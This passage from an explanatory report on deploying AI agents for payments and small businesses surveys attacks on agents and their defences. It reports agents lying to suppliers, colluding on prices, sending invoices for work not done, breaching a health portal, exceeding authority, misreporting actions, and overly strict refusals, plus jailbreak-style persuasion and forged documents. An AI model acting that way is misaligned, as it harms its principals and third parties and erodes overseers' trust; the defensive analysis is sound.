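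The agents could often recognize the scams that deceived them. When Wu and colleagues asked the agents directly whether a site was a scam, they identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. In 45% of the runs where an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually cited the user's request as their reason, as if an instruction to book a flat also authorized them to pay a suspicious deposit. A clerk who thinks her job is to get invoices paid can make the same mistake.

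### What the average hides

Even if an experiment found that clerks and agents fail equally often, the risks would differ. Suppose a fraudster sends the same forged $8,400 invoice to 100 companies, and that clerks and agents both pay 5% of forged invoices on average. If each company employs a clerk and the clerks err independently, about five companies will pay, losing $42,000 in total. If each company instead runs a copy of the same agent, and the copies all make the same decision about every document, there is a 5% chance that all 100 companies will pay, losing $840,000, and a 95% chance that none will.

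| | 100 independent clerks | 100 copies of one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of payments | 5 | 5 |
| Average total loss | $42,000 | $42,000 |
| Chance that nobody pays | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that more than ten pay | about 1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 pay | practically zero | 5% |
| Total loss in a one-in-a-hundred bad case | $92,400 | $840,000 |

Each company faces the same 5% risk either way. The difference matters to anyone exposed to all 100 payments, such as the agent's vendor, an insurer, or a large company with 100 branches.

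Real cases fall between these extremes. If n recipients each pay with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two recipients' decisions, the variance of the number who pay is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With 100 recipients and p = 5%, the standard deviation is 2.2 payments when ρ is 0 and 21.8 when ρ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 7.2, more than three times the figure for independent clerks.

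Clerks' mistakes are not fully independent, because a good forgery is more likely to fool all of them, as the email about vacation policy shows. Copies of an agent can also differ in their instructions and tools, and a model may respond differently to the same text on another try. But attacks that had beaten a model in the Gray Swan contest often worked on it again, which suggests that copies' failures are highly correlated.

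#### Rehearsal

The example assumes that the fraudster picks his forgery at random. If he can access the same model, he can test forgeries in private until one works. At a failure rate of 5%, that takes 20 tries on average, and then all 100 copies will pay. He can't do this with independent clerks, because a forgery that fools one is no more likely to fool the next.

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) shows how much it can help an attacker to tune emails against an agent beforehand. The six agents tested handled every phishing email from older public collections safely, but several failed often on new emails the researchers had tuned against them. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did much better than the rest. The tests used single emails and scored the actions the agents chose, which were not carried out.

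Rehearsal is also less useful when the fraudster cannot copy the whole system. He can pay for access to the model the furniture maker uses, but he does not have the company's supplier records. If separate software compares every invoice with the bank details on file, practising on the model alone will not show him how to get past that check.

#### Speed and the missing telephone call

Critics also point out that an agent acts within seconds, which leaves little time for second thoughts. People who fall for a phishing email also act quickly, typically in under a minute, according to Verizon. However, a clerk can more easily than an agent put an odd invoice aside and ask a colleague about it, or telephone the supplier.

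Giving an agent a way to verify claims may not be enough to protect it from deception. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) had a language model pose as a relative or another trusted contact and try to talk personal agents into sending money or disclosing secrets. In some tasks, the agents could call family members who would have truthfully denied the story. Yet every model verified less than 32% of the claims it could have checked. GPT-6 resisted best on the Chinese tasks, where 16.9% of attacks succeeded, but it verified only 13.8% of the claims. It evidently resisted mostly by refusing rather than by checking, and an agent that does this may also refuse genuine requests.

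Some agents also claimed to have done things they had not, such as calling the police. A manager who reads that the agent "confirmed the new account by phone" should therefore look for a record of the call.

Agents can also check with the wrong source. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents rightly rejected an attempt to manipulate them, but they had verified the sender's identity by asking the account that might have been compromised. Each agent then took the other's agreement as support, although both relied on the same flawed check. If the furniture maker had two such agents approve each payment, it would have much less protection than it might expect from two approvals.

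#### What agents do better

Agents have advantages over clerks. Research on phishing training suggests that staff fail mainly through lack of attention. If so, an agent that examines the four-hundredth invoice as carefully as the first should avoid many of their errors. But the company has to require the agent to check. When Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed two of their models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs.

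A company can also correct every copy of an agent at once. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying. Across three models, the warning reduced the deception rate by 24 percentage points, while completion of tasks on legitimate sites fell by three points. The training in the healthcare study improved employees' results by about two points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the agents read the warning at the start of the task, whereas the employees had to remember their training. But a company can attach a warning to every task its agents perform, which it cannot do for every employee.

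The correction may protect against only one kind of attack. When He and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 safety instructions, the success rate of ordinary social engineering on the Chinese tasks fell from 18.1% to 0.6%. When the attacker's messages also included direct commands to the agent, the attack succeeded in 45.0% of tasks with the safety instructions and 68.8% without them. A faulty update would also reach every copy at once, as a good one does.

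### Treating a model as an insider

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat advanced AI models as insider risks, the term for threats from people who already have access to a company's systems. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that Nadella's reason is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker, and that he does not think models are malicious.

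Nadella set out seven principles. No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should check its own work. Every meaningful action should leave a readable record that nobody can alter. Companies should test whole systems continually, decide for themselves what a model can access, and audit it without relying on the model. An authorised person should be able to stop a model mid-task, and companies should tell the people affected when something goes wrong. Microsoft sells security software, so it stands to gain from this advice, but the principles would apply equally to a competitor's products.

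Insider-risk practices carry over best to AI agents when they don't depend on the insider's motives. A company can give each agent its own identity, restrict what it can reach, and log what it does. These controls limit an honest clerk, a thief and a deceived agent in much the same way.

Sanctions that work on employees don't work on an agent, which has no career to lose. A company can replace a careless clerk with somebody more careful, but if it replaces one copy of an agent with another, the new copy will have the same weakness. The people who choose, configure and supervise the agent can still face consequences, which gives them a reason to test it.

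Mistakes are also harder to investigate when an agent makes them. A manager can ask a clerk why she paid a false invoice and compare her answer with what her colleagues remember. An agent's explanation is weaker evidence, and Nadella himself says that nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful. Wu and colleagues examined 220 runs in which a deceived agent had a specific concern and wrote a response as it took the harmful action. In 164 of them, the concern appeared in the agent's reasoning but in none of its responses. An investigator who read only those responses would wrongly conclude that the agent had noticed nothing.

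Some practices designed for employees need adapting for agents. Banks often require staff to take uninterrupted leave so that a stand-in might discover a fraud the absent employee has been hiding. The furniture maker could similarly have a different model re-examine a week of the agent's invoices. Separation of duties also needs adapting, because a second copy of the same model is likely to miss what the first one missed. The second check should come from a person, a different model, or a simple program that compares account numbers.

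The emergency brake can also be used on AI agents, but it will rarely stop the first false payment, which takes only seconds. It is more useful for stopping the other 99 copies of the agent, if somebody discovers the fraud before they have all read the invoice.

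## What happens when agents run a business

The critics' argument blames attackers, but an agent can lose its principal's money without one. Several companies have tested this by giving agents whole businesses to run, usually small shops. The agents failed in three ways:

- **Poor judgement**: The agent has the right aim and the authority to pursue it, but makes a bad decision, such as ordering stock that nobody wants.
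- **Excessive compliance**: The agent gives way to somebody whose wishes should not have settled the matter, such as a customer who asks for a discount.
- **Exceeding instructions**: The agent does something that nobody authorised, as the gym-booking assistant did when it removed another customer from a waiting list.

If most of an agent's losses would happen even among honest people, protection against attackers will not make it reliable.

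### Anthropic's office shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its instructions were to make a profit. Andon Labs, an AI safety company that ran the trial with Anthropic, restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

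Claudius lost money. Customers talked it into giving out discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would stop offering the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

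The agent also made mistakes when nobody was pressuring it. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below cost, because it had quoted prices without looking anything up. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. An invoice agent could similarly lose a payment by inventing a supplier's account number, even if nobody sent it a forged invoice.

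#### What the second phase fixed

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a much better shop. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had software to track customers, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and considers this one of the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London.

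Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Anthropic also says its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even if the agent had become no harder to persuade. A person still confirmed every purchase, because Claudius couldn't pay suppliers itself.

Anthropic's least successful change was to appoint a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius, the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that Cash had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius.

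All three kinds of failure continued after the improvements. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January delivery until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. This was poor judgement, since nobody had lied to them. Claudius exceeded its instructions when it responded to reports of shoplifting by offering an employee a job as a security officer, which it had no authority to do. The pay it offered was also below California's minimum wage. And it complied too readily when a member of staff claimed, without evidence, to be passing on a whole department's votes in a poll to name the chief executive. Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to run the business.

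Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, so they make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. That would explain the discounts better than it would explain what happened with the onions.

### The Wall Street Journal's trial

The Journal's staff were much more difficult customers. According to Joanna Stern's account of the trial, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a similar shop in the Journal's newsroom in mid-November 2025. The original version of Claudius kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it, but the Journal then opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists.

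One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then declared a free-for-all. A colleague invented a company rule about disclosing a person's identity in the chat, told Claudius it had broken the rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, though the Journal later returned the PlayStation.

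After a week, Anthropic brought in the version with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. It refused price cuts until the same reporter returned with a PDF stating that the shop was a public-benefit corporation with a duty to bring joy to the newsroom. She added forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers and all profit-making sales. Claudius told Cash, who accepted the news after some discussion, and everything was free again. The minutes named people in the Slack channel as board members, so either agent could have asked one of them whether the meeting had taken place.

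*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested agents on a simulated vending business and found no clear link between their breakdowns and the moment their context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, filled up. This earlier finding gives little support to the suggestion by Anthropic and Andon Labs that Claudius may have broken down because its context window had filled. A simpler explanation is that Claudius had no dependable way to tell a real order from a forged one.

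The trial is strong evidence that determined people could persuade an agent of that period to act against its employer's interests. It is weaker evidence about ordinary shops, because 70 journalists who could try anything and risked nothing are not typical customers. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it sells, and both models are now more than a year old.

### Dishonest sellers and indirect requests

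An agent that buys things faces pressure from sellers. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses such as restaurants, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay. The researchers let some sellers cheat, either with ordinary manipulation, such as inventing awards and many satisfied customers, or with prompt injection.

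Results depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every kind of manipulation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all but the strongest injections. Under prompt injection, buyers built on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b sent all their payments to the dishonest seller. The last two, both small models, also paid the seller when it invented awards or popularity. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the others from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about a buying agent that a company would choose today.

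Sellers in the same market could also profit from buyers' poor judgement without being dishonest or even knowing they had an advantage. Buyers tended to accept the first offer that arrived instead of comparing several, which gave a quick reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better product.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested agents that worked for individual owners and had email accounts, chat, file storage, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, some behaving well and others attacking. Two of the agents took each other's agreement as proof. The paper presents 11 case studies chosen to illustrate kinds of failure, so they show what can happen but not how often.

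In one case, an agent refused to give a stranger a Social Security number from an email. When the stranger instead asked for the whole email, the agent forwarded it with the number included. The request contained no false statement. The agent had apparently learned to refuse a certain kind of request without working out what complying with a different one would reveal.

In another case, a researcher changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent noticed the impersonation in a channel where it could see that the account was different. But in a new private channel, it accepted him as the owner, and at his request it deleted files and handed over administrative control. Both cases show excessive compliance, but only the impersonation required a lie and would have been stopped by a reliable identity check.

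#### Bad advice from honest people

An agent that complies too readily can also do damage when its orders come from a legitimate user. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports on a Google DeepMind experiment in which users suggested plausible but wrong ways to carry out tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks done by typing computer commands, fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss.

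The researchers planted the advice, but an honest manager who misremembers a procedure could give the same advice. If the furniture maker's finance director tells her agent to match invoices by supplier name, and two suppliers have the same name, she needs the agent to object.

### Losing money without an attacker

In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent built on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm with human baristas. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about a month later, the agent had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales. It had arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It had also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others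 it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Some of the spending went on setup costs that any new café has. The gloves are harder to justify. An Andon Labs staff member thought the agent forgot past orders once they dropped out of its context window. If so, the remedy is a stock list that the agent has to check, much like the one that helped Claudius.

Newer models have also failed to make a profit. All 15 of the real businesses listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, lost money. Agents invented and ran these businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a web browser, and that Andon Labs banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

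| Model | Businesses | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5 | 1 | $256 |

Astra lost the least money because it did very little. It spent little on advertising and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including one who wanted a Santa actor it could have supplied in time. Fable sold permit reports to builders and also sold funeral programmes, but it spent more on advertising than it earned. A company that judged the agents only by their losses would choose Astra, even though it sold nothing.

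All 15 lost money, but many human founders would also show a loss after 77 hours, since advertising costs money before it brings in customers. A better comparison is the share of people who bought something after clicking on an advertisement, which was 1.7% for Fable and about 4% for a typical business run by people. The losses do not include the cost of running the models.

#### Invoices for work nobody did

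Without such rules, some agents behaved much worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour trial in which each agent got $300 and an unlocked computer and was told to make as much money as possible. The agents made no revenue. One built on Qwen 3.8 sent so much unsolicited email that its providers blocked it. It then used a payment service to send strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Another, built on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an internet forum and bombarded them with messages.

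The experimenters cancelled the invoices at once, so the episode did little harm. But the furniture maker's agent could receive a similar false invoice from another company's agent, even with no human fraudster involved.

The Qwen agent billed strangers for nothing, which nobody had told it to do or not to do. An employee would understand that "make as much money as possible" does not include fraud. The company that gave the order would have to answer for the agent's conduct, whether the agent exceeded its instructions or followed them too literally.

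### Dishonesty in the principal's favour

Andon Labs has studied the same problem more systematically in a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, paying a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

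The agents have improved a great deal at making money. In the original test of February 2025, every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot its orders or fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average balances from the newer test, as of September:

| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
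|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

The agents could still do much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description by a research group that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance. The figure is not a measurement of what people have achieved.

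Several of these agents lied to their suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid, lowered each by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. In its notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

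Opus 5 went further when it competed against other agents. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it broke 11 truces with rivals and paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could break American competition law but later proposed similar arrangements. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part.

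The instruction to maximise one number partly explains this conduct, and the simulated suppliers lost nothing. But GPT-6 Astra had the same instructions, never lied, and made the most money, so lying wasn't necessary to do well. A company that compares agents only by profit could not tell which are honest and which might expose it to legal action.

Filters against hidden instructions would not help here, because the dishonesty comes from the agent. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found other cases in test scenarios, including models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud.

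#### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

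The breach was another failure that happened without anyone deceiving the agent, and it harmed a third party that had not chosen to use the agent. A company deciding whether to rely on an agent may consider only its own possible losses, but this case shows that others can suffer losses too.

### How well agents do long tasks

Agents do better on long technical tasks than the evidence so far might suggest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks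 with checkable answers.

Completing half of one's tasks would get an accounts clerk dismissed, so what matters to the furniture maker is how the agent does on shorter work. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that an agent is equally likely to go wrong at any moment of a task. With a time horizon of h hours, its chance of completing a task of t hours is then

2^(−t/h)

At a horizon of 27 hours, the formula gives an 81% chance of success on an eight-hour task and 99.6% on a ten-minute one, such as checking an invoice, or about one failure in every 230 invoices. The real figure could be better or worse, because checking invoices differs from software work and some invoices are much harder than others. But the calculation shows why an agent might be good at paying bills and still be poor at running a business.

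Agents do worse at office work than at software work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to keep up with changing duties over a nine-hour day while following an organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. On shorter computer tasks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

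Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. That includes the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

These findings are compatible. METR's best results come from tasks where a program or an expert can check the answer, and few tasks in a shop are like that. Nobody can look up the right number of napkins to stock, and the cost of a needless discount may never become obvious. Matching an invoice to a purchase order is much closer to those checkable tasks. The shop experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often the invoice agent will make honest mistakes, but a better guide to how it might respond to a supplier who argues.

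### If nobody could deceive an agent

If every message reaching an agent had been true and every sender had been who they claimed to be, the Journal's forged minutes and the researcher's impersonation of an owner would have failed, but much of the other damage would still have happened.

| Failure | How an attacker can use it | What would remain without deception |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive compliance | Ask, insist, or forge an order | Discounts for customers who simply ask; wrong methods suggested by honest users |
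| Poor judgement | Offer a bad bargain or a forgery that the agent is likely to accept | Rubber gloves, cubes sold below cost, the onion contract |
| Exceeding instructions | Put an obstacle in the way that the agent will break a rule to get past | Invoices to strangers, lies to suppliers, the Medicare breach |

Excessive compliance is the weakness most useful to an attacker, because he only has to find wording that the agent will obey. Poor judgement also helps him when he can predict it. For example, any seller who learns that an agent always accepts the first offer can exploit that habit. An attacker gains nothing if the agent buys too many gloves at random.

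Agents that exceed their instructions are harder to steer, but they can still be steered. In Zscaler's test, some agents that were asked only to fix a coding error bought the fake licence. An agent that stayed within its task would have left the error unfixed but not spent the money.

Deception by attackers is not the main reason to distrust agents that run whole businesses. Most of these agents would have lost money even if everyone had dealt with them honestly, and some of them deceived others. Attackers matter more for a narrow task that agents already do well. If the invoice agent, when no one is deceiving it, makes a mistake on one invoice in several hundred, and its model improves every few months, attackers will account for a growing share of the remaining risk.

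Attackers can also choose which mistakes an agent makes. An agent that misjudges its orders usually wastes amounts unrelated to what a thief would want, and the business still receives the goods. A fraudster looks for the largest payment the agent can make and an account from which nobody can recover the money. One deception can therefore cost more than a year of bad judgement, unless something outside the agent blocks the payment regardless of the reason for it, such as a spending limit the agent cannot change.

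## Limiting the harm a deceived agent can do

A spending limit that the agent cannot change is directly relevant to the critics' fourth premise, that companies cannot sufficiently limit the harm from a deceived agent. Companies use training and detectors to make deception less likely, but these don't help once an attack gets through. They also use access rules, fixed limits and delays, which restrict what the agent can do whether or not it has been deceived.

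OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, measures these restrictions by an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For the furniture maker's invoice agent, this could be making one $400 payment or spending the entire bank balance. The maximum depends on the software around the model, so a company can work it out in advance without knowing how easy the model is to fool.

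### Training and detectors

A company that buys its model benefits from training against attacks mainly by choosing a model that resists them well, since attack success rates differ so much between models. It can also add its own detector, a separate program (often a small model) that looks for hidden instructions in whatever the agent is about to read.

Attack detectors can stop an agent from doing much of its useful work. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. A detector cut the attack success rate against an agent built on GPT-4.1 from 47.0% to 9.5%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed with no attack present from 82.7% to 40.1%. Two simpler methods, marking outside text as data and repeating the user's request after it, left the attack success rate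 at 49.2% and 44.6%, respectively. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, and newer models need less help against attacks this simple.

Another option is to check what the agent is about to do instead of what it reads. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reviews each action of the company's coding agent and blocks those that look dangerous. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the classifier to known attacks.

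Many published defences against deception have failed against attackers who adapted to them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", considers a 95% catch rate a failing grade for a security product because attackers will look for the other 5%. That standard is too strict for an agent whose worst mistake is a $400 payment.

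David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, since attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. He suggests watching for failed tool calls instead. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed calls, such as refused payments, may be the first sign of an attack.

### Five limits on the invoice agent

#### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its current task requires. The invoice agent needs to read the accounts inbox, the purchase orders and the supplier file, and to request payments. It doesn't need to edit the supplier file, open personnel records or write to people outside the company.

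A deceived agent can still misuse the access it needs for its work. It can request payment of a forged invoice or write a false explanation in the accounts. Even an agent that nobody has deceived can act wrongly within its permissions. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and pays to renew it so its work can continue. The company permits the vendor and the amount, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

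David C favours a stricter version of the rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads something from an outsider, its privileges should drop to the outsider's. A supplier can submit an invoice and ask when the company will pay it, but cannot order the payment. Under this rule, an agent that has just read the supplier's PDF could not order the payment either, so separate software would have to decide whether to pay.

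#### Separate credentials

The agent should have its own account rather than use the finance director's, so that the company can restrict or cancel its access without locking her out. OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly, work only for one task and one system, and stay outside the text the model reads.

Tests at Okta, which sells identity management, show why this last point matters. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) asked an agent running on a model without the usual safety training to fill in a form on the website of an imaginary pie business. The agent entered all its passwords and keys in the box for an email address, though the form contained no request for them. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more careful but still gave up a login token. The tester, posing as an attacker who had taken over the user's chat account, got the agent to display the token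 on the computer's screen. The tester then reset the agent's memory and asked it for a screenshot.

An agent cannot disclose a password it never sees. But a deceived agent can still ask the payment tool to use the password, so a fraudster can obtain a payment without learning it. Stopping the agent may not end the danger, because a credential it has already passed to another service can keep working until it expires or someone cancels it.

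#### A list of approved payees

Ordinary software can check the account number in each payment request against a list that the agent cannot edit. Even if the agent is deceived, this check stops the most obvious attacks on the furniture maker, whether the attacker's account number comes from a hidden instruction or a convincing forged invoice.

The agent could still pay an approved supplier twice or pay for boxes that never arrived. That helps a thief only if he is the supplier or controls the supplier's bank account. The company also knows whom it paid and has a reasonable chance of getting the money back.

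A rule of this kind covers only what its writers anticipated. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a gate that checked an action's recipient before the agent acted. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gate cut the attack success rate from 4.3% to 0.5%, while task completion fell from 86.6% to 79.7%. In all three attacks that succeeded despite the gate, the agent changed the user's password, which the gate didn't cover. An early version checked a field named "recipient" but not "recipients", "cc" or "bcc", so an agent could have copied an outsider on an email.

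#### A payment cap

The payment system has to enforce the cap, because an agent that can change its own limit may be persuaded to raise it, as in the demonstration at Cornell Tech and Yale. A cap on each payment is not enough, because a deceived agent could pay an $8,400 forged invoice in 21 instalments of $400, each within the limit. The company therefore also needs a cap on the daily total, and perhaps one for each supplier.

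#### A delay before a changed account is used

Suppliers sometimes change banks, so somebody has to be able to update the list of payees. The company can wait, say, five working days before paying any new account, and notify the supplier at once through the telephone number or address already on file. This may delay a genuine supplier's payment by a few days, but it gives the supplier time to report a fraudulent change before any money is sent, provided someone reads the notice.

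The delay fails if the notice goes to a mailbox the fraudster has taken over, or if the agent can edit the contact details first. It also doesn't stop a false invoice from an account already on the list.

#### The worst case with all five

Suppose the furniture maker uses all these limits, with caps of $400 per payment and $2,000 per day, and a clerk checks the bank statement every five working days. Even if an attacker controlled the agent completely, the most he could misdirect before the check is

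$2,000 × 5 = $10,000

and all of it would go to accounts the company had already approved. The figure depends on the software that enforces the limits, but not on the attack success rate. If the company can afford to lose $10,000, the fourth premise is false for this task.

### Keeping private data away from strangers

A payment cap does not limit the damage from a leak, because nobody can recall a customer list once it has left the company. Willison's rule for preventing leaks is that an agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to content that an outsider may have written, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an outsider can write an instruction that tells it to fetch the data and send it to him. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

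It can be hard to tell whether an agent can send data out. An agent that can load an image from a web address, or offer the user a link to click, can put stolen data in the address. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route the data took. A company that connects tools from several vendors has to look for these routes itself, because no one vendor is responsible for the combination.

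Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stolen data to harmful actions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A**: It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B**: It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C**: It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, which Meta says can come from a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

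The invoice agent has all three. The company can't remove A, because suppliers are outsiders and a criminal may control even a trusted supplier's mailbox. The agent needs B to compare an invoice with the purchase order. The practical choice is to restrict C by letting the agent prepare payments but not send them. A program that checks the payee, the amount and the order could then send routine payments. If that program counts as reliable validation, the Rule of Two does not require a person to approve every invoice.

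Meta says its Rule of Two does not cover everything. The rule aims to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection, but not others, such as false information in the agent's reply. The attack on bunq's assistant needed only such a reply, so an agent can follow the rule and still help a fraudster deceive the person it works for.

### Separating the plan from the documents

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and their colleagues published CaMeL, which applies the same caution within a single task. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing an agent's work between two models, one that can use tools and one that reads strangers' text. Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. If a clerk asked CaMeL to pay the packaging firm's latest invoice provided it matched the order, the system would work roughly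 as follows.

1. A privileged model sees the clerk's request and a description of the tools, but no invoices or emails. It writes the whole plan as a short computer program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step.
3. When a step needs something from the PDF, such as the amount, a quarantined model reads the PDF and returns it. The quarantined model has no tools, and the privileged model never sees what it returns.
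4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Anything derived from the PDF keeps the PDF's label.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules. One rule might allow a payment only to an account number from the supplier file. If a value breaks a rule, the interpreter stops or asks a person.

Nothing written in the PDF can add a step to the plan, because the plan was complete before any model read the PDF. This guarantee does not depend on a model telling instructions from data. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reported that only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and *SecureClaw*, a comparison from June 2026, reported no successes in 629 attacks.

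#### What CaMeL cannot stop

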